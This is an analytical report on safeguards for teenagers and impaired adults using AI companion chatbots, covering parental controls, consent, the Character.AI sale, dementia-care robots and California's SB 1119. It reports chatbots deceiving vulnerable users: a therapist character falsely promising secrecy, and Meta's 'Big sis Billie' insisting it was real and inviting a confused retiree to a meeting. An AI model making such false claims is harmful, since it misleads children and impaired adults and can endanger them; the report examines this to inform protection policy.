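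In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, starting with a limit of two hours a day. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the company called the measures "extraordinary steps" and said they were more conservative in many respects than its competitors' policies. It relied on its own age-estimation software and an outside verification firm to enforce the restrictions.

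This works like the limits on risk in pediatric research, because no parent can permit what the company has prohibited. It relieves parents of a decision they were badly placed to make, but it also takes the service away from teenagers who were using it harmlessly, including those whose parents understood it fairly well.

OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and gave their parents more control. Its parental controls, introduced in September 2025, work only if the parent and teenager both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off voice, memory and image generation, and keep the teenager's conversations out of model training. If OpenAI's software detects signs of acute distress, a small team of people reviews the case and may alert the parent. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI then tells the parent.

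In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed and when the person is active. Users it classifies as minors automatically get stricter content settings. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age, for example with a selfie. For teenagers with inattentive parents, age prediction probably matters more than the parental controls, because it works without any action by a parent.

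### What parents see, and whether the controls work

Linked accounts do not let a parent read the conversations. The old Character.AI email contained more information about use but almost none about danger. If it listed four hours with a character called "Therapist", a parent could take that as a sign that the child was getting help.

When testers from two consumer groups tried one of Character.AI's therapist characters, it wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," and called this a promise, according to a filing by state attorneys general quoted in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). The promise was false because the company kept the conversations, and such a promise could encourage a child to confide in the chatbot instead of a parent.

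Parental controls also have to work when a teenager wants to avoid them. Geoffrey Fowler tested OpenAI's controls for the Washington Post soon after their launch. He got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account on the same computer. When he wrote about suicide from the linked teenage account, the alert took about 24 hours to reach the parent. OpenAI has since added age prediction, which may catch some unlinked accounts, and may also have sped up the alerts.

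One journalist's test cannot establish how often the alerts fail. Measuring the failure rate would require many realistic conversations written by people who know how teenagers in danger talk. Researchers would record how many alerts reached a parent, how long they took to arrive, and how many harmless conversations triggered alerts.

Even accurate monitoring software can produce mostly false alarms, because few users show signs of suicidal intent. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the same share held for a million teenagers, that would be 1,500 in a given week. Software that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,425 teenagers correctly and 9,985 by mistake, so only about one alert in eight would be right. Human reviewers can remove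 many of the mistakes, but this adds delay and lets strangers read conversations that the teenager thought were private.

Most families may never set up the controls. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the Senate in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and that about 400,000 had linked their accounts to a parent's. That is 2%, for an app that many parents know well. The share could be higher for ChatGPT because news of the lawsuits has frightened parents, but a safeguard that parents have to turn on will probably still miss most teenagers.

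### What happens to the conversations later

A teenager's messages can also outlast the company that collected them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, to pursue a court-supervised sale. The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that its privacy policy still protected them and that they could delete their accounts or export their data.

The first bidder for Character.AI wanted a court order to transfer users' chats without asking users for consent again, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Forty-two attorneys general objected. The sale involves more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The attorneys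 general also argued that the company had promised never to sell users' data, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

On December 2, the company named that bidder the winner, with an offer of more than $32 million. It denied selling data to a data buyer, since the new owner plans to keep the service running. It also said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the sale would exclude the accounts of users under 18 and the data associated with them. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

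That exclusion answers much of the objection, but it depends on the company knowing who is under 18. A 15-year-old who entered a false date of birth may count as an adult. Someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18 has an adult's account, and the promise as worded may not cover what they wrote as a child. A parent approving the app in 2023 could not have considered a bankruptcy sale three years later, but the attorneys general could, and they had standing to object for everyone at once, much as a representative for a group of children would.

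### Should parents have to agree until a child is 18?

One way to strengthen the parent's position is to require parental permission for every minor who uses an AI companion platform. The Evidence Council of Children and Screens, an organization that studies how digital media affect children, voted seven to two in favor of this. The vote reflects the expert opinion of the council's members, who are researchers and clinicians, rather than a study of what such rules achieve.

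Paul Weigle, a psychiatrist, argued that minors cannot weigh the risks of lost sleep, dangerous advice and distorted ideas about relationships against the benefits. Marc Potenza favored caution because researchers know little about the effects. Lauren Hale expected the requirement to start conversations in families. Kelly Brownell supported it but warned companies and governments not to use it as an excuse for doing nothing.

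Dimitri Christakis, a pediatrician, wrote that parents "sign consent for student field trips that likely carry less risk." The comparison is a persuasive argument for informing parents but a weaker one for their ability to decide, because a parent who signs a permission slip knows roughly what will happen at a museum, and teachers go along to supervise.

Ellen Wartella dissented over the age limit because she thought most young people are quite independent by 18. She preferred a limit of 12 or 13, as is common for other media. An English court applying the *Gillick* test could treat a mature 15-year-old differently from an impulsive one. A website cannot easily do that, so any workable rule will be too strict for some teenagers and too loose for others. A rule could at least loosen in steps, requiring a parent's permission at 13 and only notice to the parent at 16.

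Desmond Patton, the other dissenter, objected to a blanket permission rule. He feared it would replace conversations between parents and children, and that "cutting access often drives secrecy, not safety." He was especially worried about marginalized young people who need a private first step, such as a teenager thinking about coming out. He preferred to let families opt in after talking it over, with strong default safeguards.

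Hale and Patton agree that families should talk about chatbots but disagree about whether a legal requirement would help them do so. Both predictions are plausible and may hold for different families. A parent and child who already get along could use the request as a reason to talk, while a teenager who expects anger would lie about their age. Patton is right to worry about that teenager, because a child who enters an adult's date of birth also loses the protections for minors.

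The two lawsuits suggest that asking parents for permission is useful mainly because it notifies them, and that it does not replace alerts about what happens later. Had Character.AI asked Garcia in April 2023, she might well have agreed, since little was publicly known about the risks. But when her son withdrew, she would have known about the app and could have mentioned it to the therapist. The Raines already knew that Adam used ChatGPT and would probably have allowed it for homework, so a request for permission would have changed little for them. A timely warning might have changed a great deal.

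Some people reject the gatekeeper model in favor of stricter limits. Branch would ban emotionally immersive companions for minors or, failing that, require independent audits before release and monitoring afterward. Critics of bans start from what teenagers would lose. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues in *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* for better parental controls and more openness about the conversations that companions may have. It also objects that checking everyone's age threatens adults' privacy. That concern is legitimate, but parental controls also need some way to identify minors if they are to protect teenagers whose parents haven't signed up.

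### Privacy of the kind doctors give

Medicine has long allowed teenagers some privacy from their parents. Many US states let minors consent on their own to treatment for sexually transmitted infections, drug use or mental health problems. Doctors commonly spend part of a visit alone with a teenage patient, after explaining that they will keep what they hear confidential unless someone is in serious danger. For similar reasons, the research rules let a board waive parental permission when it would not protect the child.

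Privacy affects what teenagers are willing to tell adults. In a 1997 experiment, Carol Ford and colleagues played recordings of a doctor's visit to 562 high school students in California. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% when the doctor did not mention it. The promise also raised the share willing to seek care in the future from 53% to 67%. Among students who heard a promise, 72% were willing to return when it was unconditional, compared with 62% when the doctor explained the exceptions. Explaining the exceptions therefore reduced the benefit of the promise but did not eliminate it.

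A chatbot company could follow the same practice. It would tell the teenager at the start, in plain words, what triggers an alert and who receives it, and would keep everything else from the parents. A parent worried about suicide needs to know that the child may be in danger and how to respond, but usually does not need a transcript. The alert could leave out, for example, that the teenager was also writing about being gay.

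Branch wants companies to notify parents when a child is in crisis, but sometimes they should not. If the child is writing about violence at home, a message to the parents could make things worse. Doctors handle this by judging each case and calling child protection services when necessary. A chatbot company would need trained reviewers who could do the same, and it would need to let teenagers name a second trusted adult in advance.

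The medical comparison has limits. A doctor who keeps a teenager's secret has a license to lose, knows something about the family, and takes responsibility for the patient's care. When a teenager tells a chatbot the same secret, the parent doesn't find out, and no other responsible adult takes the parent's place. Confidential care is a good reason not to give parents full transcripts, but it does not justify leaving a child in danger with only a chatbot for help.

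### Therapy chatbots and the missing decision

The problem is most serious when the chatbot offers something close to treatment. In *The Integration of Artificial Intelligence-Powered Psychotherapy Chatbots in Pediatric Care*, a commentary in The Journal of Pediatrics, Moore, Herington and Tekin (2025) argue that therapy chatbots fail to serve some of a child's interests in mental health and may set those interests back. They also argue that developers have paid too little attention to the family and other people who support a child. In their view, the technology obscures who is authorizing "treatment" decisions, which weakens responsibility and shared decision-making, and it could deepen existing inequalities in care.

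The third objection is that a chatbot can give a teenager something like therapy without anyone clearly being responsible for it. In ordinary therapy, a parent, or a teenager whom the law allows to decide alone, agrees to treatment. A therapist then assesses the patient, chooses an approach, checks whether it is working, and is accountable for the result. A 15-year-old who tells a chatbot about a panic attack at midnight might receive a breathing exercise and a new way to think about school. The teenager never decided to begin treatment, the parent may not know about it, and the company's terms may describe the product as entertainment. If the advice is wrong for this child, the teenager, the parent, and the company can each reasonably say that they did not authorize it.

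Supporters of access reply that many young people cannot get a therapist. ITIF points out that a well-designed companion is available around the clock and can help users process emotions, develop ways to cope, and explore sides of themselves they are not ready to show in real life. A teenager who faces months on a waiting list, or who cannot tell anyone at home, has a strong claim to some kind of help in the meantime.

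Moore and colleagues doubt that therapy chatbots are "better than nothing" for children. Much depends on what a child would do otherwise. A chatbot that replaces talking to a school counselor or an aunt could leave the child worse off. But if the child would otherwise tell no one, a chatbot could do a lot of good by persuading them to approach one of those adults.

There is little evidence on minors. In April 2024, US regulators authorized the first app for treating major depression, but only for adults aged 22 and older. In a Dartmouth trial published in 2025, adults with depression who used a purpose-built chatbot called Therabot improved more than those on a waiting list. But staff monitored the messages and stood ready to intervene, so the trial is weak evidence of how a teenager would fare alone with a general-purpose chatbot.

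As in New York's HIV trials, a child's need for help does not justify leaving out the advocate. For therapy chatbots, the advocate could be a clinician, who would recommend a tested product, explain it to the teenager and usually a parent, and check every few weeks whether it was helping. Where the law lets a teenager seek counseling alone, the clinician could leave the parent out. With this arrangement, someone would have chosen the treatment and would be responsible for stopping it.

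That arrangement still requires an appointment, which many of these teenagers lack. A school nurse or a telephone service could make the first check, and a clinician could supervise more teenagers using a chatbot than he or she could treat in person. The arrangement would not reach a teenager who confides in a homework assistant. The assistant's maker would have to recognize when the conversation turns personal and offer the teenager a person to talk to, without waiting for a parent to find out.

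## Companion chatbots and adults with impaired judgment

A company that learns a user is 15 can restrict its chatbot or alert a parent. If a user is 76 and his judgment is failing, the company can't tell that from his date of birth, and there may be nobody with the authority to decide for him.

### Thongbue Wongbandue and "Big sis Billie"

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, describes the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey. It draws on interviews with his family and the transcript of his chats. Wongbandue had a stroke at 68. He recovered physically, but his family said he never regained the focus to cook, even at home. By early 2025, he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighborhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was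 three months away.

Bue's main social outlet beyond his family was Facebook, where he exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character created by Facebook's owner, Meta. He addressed it as a sister, and it flirted with him, claimed to have more than sisterly feelings for him and proposed a meeting. Bue wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. When he asked repeatedly whether Billie was real, the chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him an address in New York and a door code.

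On March 25, 2025, Bue packed a suitcase. Linda suspected that someone meant to rob him, and reminded him that he no longer knew anyone in the city. She put their daughter Julie on the phone to talk him out of going, distracted him with an errand to the hardware store, and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police. According to Linda, the officers said they couldn't stop Bue from leaving, but they persuaded him to carry a tracking device. That evening the family watched the device move about two miles and stop. Bue had fallen in the dark near a parking lot, and he died three days later.

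His family didn't find the messages until the day after his fall. A notice at the top of the chat labeled the messages as AI-generated, but the chatbot's first few texts had pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name. Her picture had a blue check mark next to it, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

Meta declined to comment on Bue's death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people. Its internal guidelines did not restrict such claims or proposals to meet users in person. After Reuters asked about the guidelines, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic roleplay with children but kept those that allowed it with adults. Four months after Bue's death, Billie was still inviting users, including a Reuters reporter, on dates.

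The chatbot's part in Bue's death was indirect, since a man hurrying to meet a real friend could have fallen in the same place. But Bue made the trip only to meet the chatbot. Julie thought he would probably have stayed at home if it had not claimed to be real, which is plausible because he kept asking whether it was.

### Why the rules for children fit adults badly

The law generally assumes that young children cannot make serious decisions and that adults can. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires everyone to assume that an adult has capacity until someone shows otherwise, and an unwise choice is not enough to show that they lack it. A person lacks capacity for a decision only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate a choice. US states have their own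 rules but start from the same presumption.

Capacity also depends on the decision. Bue may have been able to decide what to eat but unable to judge whether Billie existed. In a 2019 case about an adult with a learning disability, an English judge listed what someone must understand to have capacity to use the internet and social media, including that people met online "may not be who they say they are". A current list would also have to include the possibility that someone met online is a chatbot.

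Nobody assessed Bue, so nobody knows whether he would have passed such a test. The chatbot's lie makes his case harder to judge, because a person with full capacity can also make a bad decision after getting a false answer to a direct question. Setting off for the station after a truthful answer would have been much stronger evidence that he lacked capacity.

A child gains legal authority on a known birthday, so a company can ask for a user's age. It has no similarly simple fact to ask for when a user has dementia, because capacity can decline gradually and a person may be able to make a decision in the morning but not at night.

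An impaired adult may also have no proxy. Parents have authority over a child from birth, but marriage does not give a wife general authority over her husband. She would need a court appointment or a power of attorney signed while he still had capacity. A medical power of attorney would normally cover his treatment but not his Facebook messages. Linda was as attentive as any parent, but she does not appear to have had the legal power to keep her husband at home.

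In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford University cited Bue's case as evidence that vulnerability isn't limited to children. He worried that lawmakers would rely too much on age checks.

### Deciding as the person would have decided

People deciding for an adult often use a different standard from the best interests standard used for children. Adults leave evidence of what they valued, so doctors in many places ask a relative or other surrogate for a substituted judgment, meaning the choice the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that the surrogate should choose the same.

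Relatives often misjudge what a patient would want. Researchers usually test this by asking patients which treatments they would want in imagined situations, then asking each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

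Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates' predictions with those of a crude rule based on what most Americans want. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%, so knowing the patient personally gave surrogates no measurable advantage. Surrogates may do worse in real emergencies, when they are grieving and under stress.

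High scores can also hide poor judgment. A 2013 study of stroke decisions, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, found that surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time overall across 200 pairs. Nearly every patient preferred a clot-dissolving drug to no treatment, so a surrogate could do well by guessing that preference. Patients were more divided on whether to join a trial with an adaptive design, and agreement on that question was no better than chance. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* states that surrogates in general do no better than chance, which seems too sweeping. But it adds that about 30% of patients change their own preferences unpredictably, so even a careful surrogate may be relying on a preference the patient no longer holds.

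Findings from dementia research are similar but vary more. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found that surrogates' accuracy ranged from 33% to 100% across studies, with a median of 71%. Evidence is mixed on whether talking with the patient beforehand improves accuracy. In a 1998 study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates were more accurate if the patient had discussed end-of-life care with them in detail. *I Wish I Knew*, a later study of older couples, cites evidence that such talks mainly make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know.

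Clayton and colleagues include an experiment in which surrogates predicted what the person they represented would want. All those who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard only a description. The experiment had only 14 pairs, so this is very weak evidence, but it suggests that families should watch a chatbot in use before discussing whether a relative would want one.

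### Preferences about a technology the person never knew

More than 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review concerned life-saving or life-sustaining treatment, which many people have opinions about. Someone who developed dementia before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 may never have thought about companion chatbots.

The closest evidence on how proxies would decide about AI comes from *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales* (Pruski, Rollings and Withers, 2026). In four focus groups, 21 people, including retirees, health professionals and students aged 16 to 18, discussed how they would decide about AI in the care of someone who could not consent. They broadly agreed that they would use the same standards as for themselves, but would refuse AI if they knew the person disliked it. One student would override that dislike if only AI could save the person's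 life, but not if it merely made care faster.

Pruski and colleagues conclude that AI in healthcare does not appear to pose new problems for proxies. This may be true of a program that helps a doctor read a scan, but a companion chatbot talks to the person for hours with no doctor involved. The researchers did not specifically recruit people who lacked capacity, and many participants had worked in healthcare. They also say the subject needs more study.

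Even a known dislike of AI can be hard to interpret. A woman who said in 2005 that she never wanted a machine for company had never used one that could discuss her garden. A relative who tries to work out what she would think of today's chatbots may report their own opinion instead.

The person's general values are probably a better guide. Clayton and colleagues cite a study of 267 people with cognitive impairment and their surrogates. The surrogates could generally tell which values mattered to the person, but underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24 values. A daughter may therefore know that her mother hated being lied to or kept her marriage private, even if she doesn't know whether her mother would have liked a chatbot. That knowledge is more useful for ruling out particular features than for approving a whole product.

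The moral claim is disputed too. Suppose the same woman is now visibly happy whenever a robot speaks to her. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1993 that the wishes people formed while competent should govern their care in dementia, because those wishes express their view of their life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that the person may no longer care about those wishes, and that her present experience matters. Dresser's view is more persuasive for a robot than for life-saving treatment, because the family can let the woman try the robot and remove it if she becomes upset. Her earlier values should still count for things she can no longer notice, such as a company selling her conversations.

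### Supporters and advocates

Supported decision-making avoids much of this guesswork by leaving the decision with the person. Someone they trust helps them understand the options and express a choice. In 2015, Texas became the first US state to recognize formal agreements for this kind of support.

*Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia* describes how researchers got consent in New Zealand care homes. They gave easy-to-understand information to each resident and a supporter the resident had chosen, met them to answer questions, and gave them time to think. A form recorded who was present and how to withdraw. Residents could also state in advance whether they wanted to continue if they became less able to consent.

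The supporter could sit beside the person and ask the chatbot whether it is human. They could agree what to do if it asked for money or suggested a meeting. Someone with early dementia could also record which relative may read the messages later, and when. But the supporter may not understand the chatbot either, and could steer the person's choice. The method also needs the person's cooperation, and Bue brushed off Linda's questions about whom he was visiting.

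England provides independent mental capacity advocates for some people who have nobody suitable to speak for them. The health service or local council must appoint one before certain serious treatments or long-term moves into a hospital or care home. Councils may also appoint one when they suspect abuse, even if the person has family. The advocate can meet the person in private, read relevant records and propose alternatives. The body making the decision must consider the advocate's report. The advocate can challenge the decision but does not make it. The right to see records is an important advantage over the US rule on advocates for foster children in research.

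Bue would not have qualified for an advocate in England, because he had a devoted family, nobody had found that he lacked capacity, and no public body was making a decision about him. A care home that gives residents a companion chatbot would not normally have to involve an advocate either. Parliament could require one when a resident lacks capacity and has no relatives, but that would not help people who use chatbots alone at home.

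### Robots and chatbots in dementia care

Researchers who test talking machines on people with dementia often settle the question of consent by choosing participants who can still give it. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Co-STAR*, placed a small robot that leads memory and language exercises in nine homes for a week. All nine participants had the capacity to consent, and their spouses or partners also consented where applicable. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes a study that excluded people whose dementia was beyond an early stage or who had no caregiver willing to take part.

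The ethics committee for a Korean trial, *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression*, accepted a dementia screening test as evidence that participants could express their wishes. The trial did not separately assess their capacity to consent. The screening test is a doubtful substitute because a general test of cognition does not show whether someone understands a particular study.

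In *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement*, researchers on a specialist dementia ward considered written consent too burdensome, so an assistant instead asked patients for verbal assent and looked for agreement or refusal in their faces and body language. Posters informed families about the research. This approach let more impaired patients take part, but informing relatives is not the same as asking their permission. In England, researchers must generally stop doing anything to which a participant without capacity appears to object, even if the person only shows signs of resistance.

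In *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India*, a trained psychologist scored the attention and attitude of 11 people with dementia in India as they tried three robots. A trained observer could notice distress that the person does not put into words, but people who use a commercial chatbot at home do not have one.

These methods leave the most impaired people poorly represented. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025) reviewed 26 studies with 558 participants, but only 14 studies reported how severe the dementia was. In those, 93 people had mild dementia, 49 moderate and 22 severe.

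The benefits look real but modest. Chan, Ng and Liu (2026), in *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, reviewed 40 studies of chatbots and robots. The best result for cognition came from a Korean trial of 66 people, in which those who used the robot gained an average of 3.9 points on a 30-point test. Their depression did not improve significantly more than the comparison group's. Most of the other evidence is weak, since Chan and colleagues judged 25 of the 32 non-randomized studies to have a serious or critical risk of bias. Some of the strongest evidence came from a trial of 274 caregivers, in which an automated education program reduced depression and feelings of burden after a month.

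Only eight of the 40 studies used large language models or other generative AI. Chan and colleagues report that such systems made conversations 18 times as long. People may have enjoyed these conversations, or the chatbot may have taken up time they would have spent with family. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes a test in which eight people with early-stage dementia used a companion based on OpenAI's GPT-4 for a month. They valued its novelty but wanted more meaningful conversation, and stressed that it could not replace people.

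The robot in *Co-STAR* was less like a commercial companion because all its lines were prepared before it entered a home, so somebody could check them. Participants completed 31 sessions, about half the number planned. They most often missed sessions because no caregiver was available. Henry, who was 98 and lived alone, completed none. Esther also lived alone and could not swipe to unlock the tablet, but she completed five sessions and talked to the robot in the morning and sometimes before bed.

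Attachment like Esther's can be a benefit until someone takes the robot away. In a trial with 103 nursing-home residents that Chan and colleagues include, a companion robot reduced caregivers' distress over residents' psychiatric and behavioral symptoms by week 16. The symptoms returned after the researchers withdrew it. This suggests that the robot was helping, so families should ask how long a company will keep a companion running before introducing one. Four of the nine people in *Co-STAR* asked to keep their robot for longer.

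### Protection that does not depend on a diagnosis

People in these studies had been diagnosed or screened, and usually had someone nearby. Bue was still waiting to be screened, and his family did not know about the chatbot. Safeguards that begin with a finding of incapacity would have come too late for him.

Some protections could apply to every adult. A company could stop its chatbots from claiming to be human when a user sincerely asks, and from inviting users to meetings that cannot happen. These protections would respect the presumption of capacity, because adults who want a romantic roleplay could still have one, knowing they were talking to a chatbot. They would also protect people who are lonely or easily deceived but have no impairment.

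Notices alone are a weaker safeguard than truthful answers to users' questions. Horwitz reports that New York requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Bue's chat began with a notice, and the transcript was only about a thousand words long, so a three-hour reminder might never have appeared. A truthful answer would have reached him while he was wondering whether he was talking to a person.

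Meta's system also had Bue's messages, which his family lacked. The messages were often garbled, and in them he said that he had had a stroke and was confused. Software cannot diagnose dementia from this, and trying to would insult many healthy people. But it could stop flirting and state plainly that no woman is waiting in New York, which would do little harm if the user turned out not to be impaired.

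American brokerage firms offer a model for involving relatives without first declaring a customer incapable. The firms must ask customers to name a trusted contact and can call that person if they suspect financial exploitation. They may also temporarily hold suspicious withdrawals by customers aged 65 or over. A chatbot company could invite every adult user to name a contact and agree with the user in advance on a few events that would prompt a call to that person, such as a plan to travel to meet a character. If Bue had named Linda, she could have learned who his friend was before he left, and shown him the messages instead of hiding his phone.

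## California's 2026 chatbot law: risk assessments and independent audits

California has made several safeguards of this kind compulsory for users under 18. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). Companies will have to assess the risks to children before they release a companion chatbot, and large companies must also pay for independent audits.

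A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or do certain other harmful things. He feared that this might amount to a total ban. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure on chatbots but dropped it after other child-safety groups objected. The new bill built on that measure, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

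### Who must comply, and how they learn a user's age

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. It exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that offer one only to their staff, but it has no such exemption for schools that teach children.

Under the law, a chatbot is a companion if it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) point out that this definition depends on what the system can do, not how the company advertises it. The law therefore probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps like Character.AI.

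An operator can determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. To determine age, it will mostly rely on a signal from the user's phone or computer. Another California law requires operating systems to request an age when someone sets up an account and to send apps the user's age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The signal is only as accurate as the age entered, but a parent setting up a child's phone can easily enter the right one.

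A chatbot that runs in a web browser might not receive the signal. If it doesn't, its operator must meet a standard from California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong report that the attorney general's draft rules would accept an age estimate from a facial scan, a government ID, or a cryptographic proof that reveals only whether the user is a minor, but not the user's own statement of their age.

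Protecting everyone does not avoid age checks entirely, so it may be less private than it looks. The operator must keep the children's time limits and memory settings for every user unless it actually knows that the user is an adult. An adult who wanted to chat for more than two hours a day would therefore have to prove their age.

A company that excludes minors must determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but most of the other duties do not apply. Some companies will probably find it cheaper to turn children away than to make a chatbot safe for them, as many research institutions did with foster children.

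### The risk assessment

An operator that admits children must assess the risks before it releases a new chatbot or changes an existing one substantially. The law lists four kinds of harm:

- physical or financial harm that is reasonably foreseeable
- psychological or emotional harm that is severe and reasonably foreseeable, judged by its effect on "a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
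- unlawful discrimination

The psychological category is the narrowest. A depressed 15-year-old may be badly hurt by a reply that most teenagers would ignore, and it is unclear whether that counts as harm to a reasonable child. A gradual loss of interest in friends may also not count as "severe".

The company chooses how to test for these harms. It must summarize its results and methods, and if it used only publicly available tests, it must justify not running others. It must describe any child-safety experts it consulted on new tests, but it does not have to consult any. The law does not specifically require tests of long conversations, where a chatbot's safeguards are more likely to fail.

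The June draft would have required companies to consider differences between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities, and data from actual use, according to the Assembly committee. The final law leaves out this list, so a company could apparently comply without finding out whether its chatbot affects 12-year-olds differently from 17-year-olds.

CalMatters (2026) records that one draft of the bill required operators to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of these harms to a minor, a duty that would have worked somewhat like the limit on risk in pediatric research. The final law requires only that a company take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it has identified. A company could therefore release a chatbot that still carried a serious risk, as long as its measures were reasonable, and no outsider would have to agree that the remaining risk was acceptable.

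The assessment also stays with the company. The public sees a child safety policy, which describes the company's protections only at a high level.

### What parents can change

By default, a child's chatbot must not use earlier conversations in later ones or send push notifications. It must limit the child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so they protect children whose parents never set one up. This is much better than relying on controls that parents have to switch on, because most parents probably never do.

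The rule on memory is looser for users aged 16 and 17. The wording is awkward, but it appears to let a company turn memory on by default for them if the company has effective safeguards, such as limits on long conversations, against "degradation" of its child-safety measures. Lawmakers evidently knew that a chatbot can become less safe over time.

Parents can judge time limits and notifications fairly well, because they can see whether a child is losing sleep. Memory is harder to judge, because a parent may turn it on so that the chatbot remembers a child's difficulties with fractions, without knowing how months of stored conversations will affect its replies on other subjects.

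Companies must also let parents block a child under 16 completely, but the law does not require this for older teenagers. This fits the older description of custody as a "dwindling right", which Lord Fraser endorsed in *Gillick*, although the California law uses the teenager's age rather than their understanding.

Operators must take reasonable measures to stop 14 kinds of chatbot behavior toward children, whatever a parent wants. These include claiming to be human or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and discouraging a child from taking breaks. They also include trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. The rules cover several of the dangers that a parent would be least likely to notice when trying out a chatbot.

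### When a child is in danger

Every operator that admits children needs a plan for conversations about suicide and self-harm, including a clear referral to a crisis service. If the operator decides that a threat is credible and imminent, it must notify a linked parent, connect the child directly to a crisis line, or both. It cannot notify the parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child.

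The exception for children who may be in danger at home is sensible. But because the company can choose the crisis line, it may comply without telling a linked parent that their child is about to attempt suicide. Under the April draft, a parent with a linked account would have been notified within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). If the Raines' allegations are true, the final law would not clearly have required OpenAI to alert them, even if they had linked their account to their son's.

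Parents have a stronger right to know after a child is harmed than before. A company that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must notify a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

### When the duties begin

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Duty to determine age or protect everyone |
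| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, default settings, crisis plans, behavior rules and limits on using children's data |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general's complaint system and for companies' first tests of whether families can use the safety features |
| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for large companies' first audits of existing chatbots |
| January 1, 2032 | End of the audit exemption for smaller companies |

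The law may leave users a company knows are minors with less protection in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026. It deletes California's existing rules for these users, including reminders every three hours that the chatbot is not human, and nothing in the text delays that deletion. The replacement rules do not start until July. California keeps its requirement for a suicide protocol and its general rule against misleading users about whether they are talking to a human.

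### Who exercises judgment

Several people have a part in protecting the child, but most of the decisions belong to the company.

| Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|
| Company | Which tests to run, how to reduce risks, whether an update is substantial, and whether a threat of suicide is credible and imminent |
| Auditor | Whether the company set up the required policies and followed them |
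| State | Which age checks are good enough, whether there is cause to demand an audit report, and whether to sue |
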